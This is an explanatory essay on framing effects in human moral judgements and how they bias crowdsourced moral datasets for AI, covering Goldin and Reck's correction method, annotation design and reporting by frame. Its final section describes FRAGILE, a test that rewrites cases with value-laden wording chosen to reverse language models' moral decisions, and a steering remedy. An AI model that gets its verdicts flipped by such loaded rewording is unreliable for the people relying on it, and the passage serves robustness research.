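This argument doesn't require us to know the moral truth. Suppose a woman calls diverting the trolley wrong after reading the kill wording, but would have called it acceptable after reading the save wording. If the wording is morally irrelevant, one of those answers must be mistaken, even if we can't tell which. But someone who gives the same answer under both wordings could still be wrong both times. Experiments can therefore expose unreliable judgements without being able to show that any judgement is reliable, a limit that McDonald and colleagues also acknowledge.

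Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but argues that frames would have to determine people's verdicts often, not just influence some of them. To estimate how often they do, she compared the percentages of people who gave a verdict under different frames. In one experiment, by Haidt and Baron, a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a defect. 88% of participants thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger if they read the stranger version first, but only 66% did if they read the friend version first. Across 30 significant effects, the average gap was about 20 points, so she concluded that about 80% of judgements would stay the same if the frame changed. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a justified belief, and 20% is well below that.

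The statistical objection is that a gap between two groups measures only the net change, so 80% is the largest share of judgements that could survive a change of framing, not an estimate of the share that does. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) raise a similar objection to the philosopher Joshua May's claim that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements in small ways. They add that framing would be a problem even if his estimates were right.

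Demaree-Cotton's estimate also covers only one frame at a time. A crowd worker may face a loaded verb, an unusual run of earlier cases and a suggested label at once. If three such influences each had an independent 20% chance of determining the worker's answer, the chance that at least one did would be 49%. Demaree-Cotton raises this problem and notes that nobody had tested how frames combine. She also suspects that people's judgements of everyday cases, on which they hold strong opinions, are steadier than their judgements of trolley problems. If so, framing is mostly a risk in contested cases.

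McDonald and colleagues say that how much unreliability is acceptable depends on the stakes. A developer might tolerate a 20% error rate in labels about party etiquette but not in labels used to decide who gets a kidney. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when it doesn't change their verdict. This matters for any dataset that stores ratings or percentages.

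People's intuitions about which features of a case matter may be steadier than their verdicts. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect intuitions about relevance. A project could therefore ask people whether a patient's age should count at all, as well as which patient they would choose. The answers to the first question could not replace the verdicts, because they would not show how much age should count.

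### What a choice of words tells the reader

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument assumes that the wording is irrelevant. A reader may disagree, because people usually have reasons for describing things as they do.

In *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie describe an example in which people give more money to a research team when they read its success rate than when they read the equivalent failure rate. But speakers are more likely to mention a team's success rate when the team generally impresses them, so a listener who hears it learns something about the speaker's opinion, and it is sensible to use that information.

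Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. They argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if the frames are equivalent in this sense. Their examples describe a single attribute of a single thing, such as beef that is 75% lean or 25% fat. They leave open whether the argument also applies to choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem.

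Recent evidence suggests that good readers can be *more* open to some frames. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 1,593 people. In the first, everyone read that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys sound like the standard, and the other reversed the two. Participants then chose which group was naturally more skilled. They also took a test of how well they picked up this kind of implication in sentences about invented groups. Those who chose the group that the text treated as the standard got 80% of the test questions right, compared with 70% for the others. A project that dropped every worker whose answers varied with the wording might lose some of its most perceptive readers.

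If software picks the wording of a case at random, the wording carries no information about the case, but workers do not know that. They infer from it what they would in an ordinary conversation, and the inference goes into the dataset as if it were a judgement of the facts. The inference is reasonable, but the team still has to deal with the resulting shift in the labels. When the narrator wrote the text, as on r/AmItheAsshole, the wording can be evidence. A man who writes that he "ruined" his sister's party may be admitting fault, and a rewrite in neutral language would remove that evidence.

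### Judgements that people construct on the spot

Many psychologists think that people often form a judgement only when someone asks for it, though both sides of this debate can talk as if each person already had one opinion that a frame either reveals or hides. On the psychologists' view, the lives-saved wording helps to create a preference about the disease programmes more than it distorts an existing one. This account fits the reversals that Landy and colleagues found between rating acts separately and comparing them directly.

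A constructed judgement need not be random. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* proposes that the mind builds a temporary ranking of the options for each frame and then applies it consistently. To test this, the researchers asked 1,745 people to judge 21 scenarios about sacrificing civilians to save soldiers, in which between 1.17 and 7 soldiers would survive for every civilian sacrificed. Each person then judged the same 21 scenarios under a second frame. Careless answers would conflict within each set of 21, whereas building a new ranking for each frame would produce choices that changed between the sets but were consistent within each one.

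The two "frames" in this experiment differed in people's willingness, which most readers would count as a fact of the case, so changing an answer in response to it is not a framing effect in the narrow sense. The design is still a useful warning about quality checks, because a worker whose 50 labels are perfectly consistent may be applying a ranking she would not have used under another wording.

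Judgements also change for better reasons. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, both or neither when someone changes their mind about who should receive a kidney. They think the system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness or a lapse of attention. Both kinds of change seem to occur in their data. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

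However, relying on fewer features is not clear evidence of reflection. A participant might have decided that past crimes should not affect medical care, or she might have got bored and stopped reading that line, and her choices would look the same either way. It would help to ask participants for a reason when their answers change, and to ask the same question again later, since a considered change should last. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time, people who had already reversed a judgement were especially likely to reverse it again, which looks more like noise than reflection.

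### Estimating opinion from two wordings

Some information about people's views survives even when each person sees only one frame. Two economists, Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out how to extract it, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version in 2020. Their method concerns choices between two options under two frames, and makes four assumptions:

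- What a person prefers does not depend on the frame.
- The people who see one frame do not differ systematically from those who see the other. Random assignment ensures this.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

The last assumption lets us count the people who would answer consistently, without asking anyone twice. In the disease problem, the lives-saved wording pushes people towards the certain programme, and the deaths wording pushes them towards the gamble. Someone who chooses the certain programme after reading about deaths would therefore also have chosen it after reading about lives saved. Of Tversky and Kahneman's students, 22% did this. By the same reasoning, the 28% who chose the gamble after reading about lives saved would have chosen it under either wording. The other 50%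 would choose whichever programme the wording favours.

Support for the certain programme among consistent people is therefore 22 ÷ (22 + 28), or 44%. In general,

support among consistent people = low ÷ (low + 1 − high)

where "low" and "high" are the shares who choose the option under the two frames. For the whole population, the method gives only a range. If everyone who follows the frame really prefers the gamble, support for the certain programme is 22%. If they all prefer certainty, it is 72%.

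The next table shows how much these results depend on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Support among consistent people | Support among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 44% | 22% to 72% |
| The frame may push people in either direction | 0% to 44% | 0% to 94% |
| All four, but 10% of answers flip at random | 40% | 15% to 78% |

The third row allows for noise, which Goldin and Reck's basic formula leaves out. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the person would usually say under that wording. If a share t would usually choose the certain programme, the recorded share is 0.1 + 0.8t. Solving for t changes the 22% to 15% and the 72% to 77.5%. Only 15% would choose the certain programme under both wordings, 22.5% would choose the gamble under both, and 62.5% would follow the frame.

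Noise thus makes people look less susceptible to framing than they are, because some who usually follow the frame answer against it by accident. The only way to measure this effect is to repeat some questions with the same wording. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, 14% of judgements crossed the midpoint after a week. If the two answers are equally noisy and their errors are independent, each has about an 8% chance of being a slip, which would put consistent support for the certain programme at 41%. If the chance were 22%, estimated consistent support would drop to zero, because slips alone would explain everyone who chose the certain programme after reading about deaths.

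Sampling error is a further problem. Goldin and Reck (2018) give a formula for it in their *Online Appendix* and warn that the estimate is imprecise when few people are consistent. For Tversky and Kahneman's 307 students, the formula gives a margin of about 10 points either side of 44%, which is too wide to tell whether most consistent students preferred the gamble. With only five labels under each wording, the margin would exceed 50 points. The method suits a few important questions with hundreds of answers each, or groups of similar items, but not the individual items of an ordinary dataset.

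Counting only people whose answer does not depend on the wording is still better than averaging the two wordings, which pulls the result towards 50% because people who follow the frame count once on each side. Goldin and Reck point out that this difference could decide a referendum that requires more than a simple majority. Suppose 80% support a rule under one wording and 60% under another. The average is 70%, but among people whose answer does not depend on the wording, support is 60 ÷ (60 + 20), or 75%. A rule that needed three-quarters of the vote would therefore pass only if people who follow the frame were excluded.

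### Where the method fits moral judgements badly

Consistent people may not be typical. Goldin and Reck applied their method to a company pension plan that 49% of employees joined when they had to sign up and 86% joined when enrolment was automatic. They estimated that 63% of employees were consistent and that 78% of those wanted the pension. But groups with a higher share of consistent employees also had a higher share who wanted the pension, so the 78% could not be assumed to represent all employees. Adjusting for pay, age, sex and race gave an estimate of 75% for the whole workforce. A different model, in which people stick with the default when they have little to gain by changing it, gave 69%.

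A moral dataset could have the same problem if, for example, people with strict rules against killing resist reframing more than others do. The organisers could adjust for religion or age, but that works only if people swayed by the framing hold the same views as people of the same religion and age who answer consistently.

Another approach, suggested by Goldin and Reck, is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. In their invented example about sharing personal data, this raises the proportion of consistent customers from 75% to 95%, but the proportion who consistently agree to share their data rises only from 40% to 45%. Of the 20% who have become consistent, then, only a quarter want to share. For moral questions, this approach might produce hardly any newly consistent people to study. The obvious way to make people more consistent is to give them more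 time to think, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that asking people to wait and reflect did not reduce order effects.

Some frames also push different people in opposite directions, which violates the fourth assumption. Demaree-Cotton tabulates an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich on whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others.

| Who would have to shoot | Philosophers who said "obliged" | Others who said "obliged" |
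|---|---|---|
| "You" | 36% | 19% |
| "Jim" | 9% | 53% |

Using "you" instead of "Jim" made philosophers more likely to see an obligation and other people less likely. In a sample with equal numbers of each, about 28% would see an obligation with "you" and 31% with "Jim", so the wording would seem to matter little. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a pure framing effect, since readers know things about themselves that they don't know about Jim. Still, anyone who uses the method should check whether the wording shifts all subgroups in the same direction.

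The third assumption fails when both frames share a bias. If both wordings of a question force people to choose between saving men and saving women, someone who picks the women both times looks consistent, even if they would have preferred a car that ignored gender. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can correct only for frames the researcher has varied.

If people construct their judgements when asked, even the first assumption is doubtful, because half the students may have had no view of the disease programmes independent of the frame. Goldin and Reck also allow for this position, which lets an analyst stop at the 44% and treat that half as having no preference to recover. In a dataset, "depends on the wording" would then be a more accurate label than either verdict.

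### Changing how people answer

Preventing a shift is usually easier than correcting for it. Randomising the order of items takes almost no effort, provided the software records the order each worker saw. It stops one early case from shifting everyone's later answers in the same direction. It does not change the mix of cases, so a petty theft will still tend to get a low rating in a batch of mostly serious offences. The batch therefore needs to resemble the cases the finished model will be used on.

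Using several wordings need not require more labels, because a team can split ten workers into two groups of five and give each group a different wording. The extra work is writing the second version and checking that it states the same facts. Testing a random sample of a few hundred items this way would show how sensitive that kind of item is to wording on average, but not which individual labels depend on it.

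Letting people answer that the options are equal or that they are undecided prevents the errors behind the dispute over the Moral Machine, but leaves fewer decisive answers. In the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, people who could flip a coin did so in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. A team would have to collect about 42% more answers to get the same number of definite choices. That is reasonable if the alternative is to record preferences that people do not have.

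The organisers of a voting site can ask for an answer before they reveal the tally. The tally cannot have influenced that first answer, though visitors may have seen the case discussed elsewhere. If the site lets people revise their answer afterwards, it should store both answers, because the second may reflect something they learned. Some visitors will leave if they have to vote first, so the site should also count how many do.

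Where workers correct a model's suggestions, a random subset of items should go to workers who see no suggestions. About 400 items are enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often the model matches unassisted labels, regardless of dataset size. With five workers per item, that means 2,000 labels. Suggestions may also save less time than they seem to. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unassisted workers spent less time on each excerpt than workers who saw suggestions, although those who saw suggestions also had an extra question to answer.

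### Warnings, checklists and discussion

Warning workers about bias is easy, but it suits some tasks better than others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) asked crowd workers to judge whether statements were biased. Workers with strong opinions on the topic gave skewed labels, and the researchers were able to reduce the skew. The worker's own opinion is a source of error in that task, but it is what the organisers of a moral dataset want to record, so telling workers to set it aside would defeat the purpose.

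A warning about wording may also fail because workers don't know how to correct for its influence. In Holmes and colleagues' study, the wording of sentences comparing girls and boys shifted the share of participants choosing boys by 22 points among those who said the sentences influenced their answer, and by 42 points among the others. But in the second experiment, which used groups with no stereotype attached, recognising the influence did not reduce it. People seem to resist an implication when they have a reason to reject it, and a general warning does not give them one. These participants also noticed the sentences without prompting, so the comparison does not show what a warning would do.

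*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws and colleagues, 2021) offers task designers a twelve-item checklist adapted from business psychology. It takes little time to complete and can prompt a team to notice a loaded example or a pre-filled answer before paying for thousands of labels. It cannot measure the shift in judgements that remains, so it does not replace testing a second version of the task.

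Discussion is more expensive, and the case for it is weaker than one might expect. Rehren and Blunden examined the claim that people improve their moral beliefs by noticing inconsistencies and using reasoning to resolve them. Defenders of this claim mainly cite three papers on order effects, none of which measured that kind of reasoning. Nearly 80% of the published studies on reasoning and moral judgement used sacrificial dilemmas, so they provide little evidence about ordinary disputes.

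A group discussion also exposes people to social cues, so twelve people who end up agreeing may have found a good argument or followed a confident speaker. Organisers should collect private answers before and after the discussion, and run several groups on the same case. If the groups start from different wordings but reach the same verdict, discussion has probably reduced the effect of the frame.

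### Reporting results by frame

If a dataset stores the wording, order and suggested label alongside each answer, later users can make their own corrections. Publishing these details takes little extra work once the software has recorded them. For the disease problem, "72% under one wording and 22% under the other" is much more useful than a single label.

Reporting scores separately for each wording can also make comparisons between models fairer. In the invented set of ten everyday cases, one model scored 60% under the first wording and 90% under the second, and the other scored the reverse. The majority label was the same under both wordings in seven cases, and each model matched six of those. The models differed only on the three cases where the crowd's verdict depended on the wording. A benchmark should report those cases separately rather than delete them, because a test of only stable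 cases would leave out the hard questions.

### Making the model steadier

Developers can also try to make a model less sensitive to framing after training. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAGILE, a test that rewrites cases with language that favours a particular value, emphasis on short-term or long-term consequences, or a more vivid description of an option. These changes reversed 28.6% of decisions on average across three small open models.

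Some of those reversals would have happened with any rewording, so the researchers also tested plain paraphrases. The table gives the share of decisions on moral dilemmas that changed after reframing, then the share that changed after a paraphrase.

| Change | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 38.0% / 14.3% | 33.4% / 12.4% | 42.6% / 13.1% |
| Short or long term | 11.5% / 15.5% | 9.9% / 13.2% | 26.1% / 13.3% |
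| Vivid description | 12.9% / 12.7% | 9.6% / 8.8% | 12.5% / 9.2% |

For moral dilemmas, only the value-laden narration had a large effect on all three models. Some of these rewrites arguably change the facts. One turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a careful human reader might judge the two differently. The researchers also chose each frame to oppose the model's original choice, so the rates measure how easily someone could change a model's answer, not how often ordinary variation would change it.

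Hwang and colleagues report that simpler remedies, such as special prompts, made the models more sensitive to framing. Their own method, VALIGN, has three parts. It gives the model a stable set of values to refer to, and it shifts the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) towards decisions that fit those values. It also removes the part of the hidden states that varies with time horizon and vividness. For a single direction u of length 1, removing that part from a hidden state h means computing

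new h = h − (h · u)u

VALIGN reduced reversals for all three kinds of framing. The last step is risky because the timing of a harm can matter morally, and a model that ignores timing may make more consistent but worse judgements.

No method of this kind can repair the human data. If a developer trains a model only on answers to the lives-saved wording of the disease problem, the model learns to choose the certain programme, and VALIGN might then make it do so whatever the wording. The model would be consistent but would disagree with 78% of the people who read about deaths. The developer would still have to show some people the other version to find out that the training answers depended on the wording.
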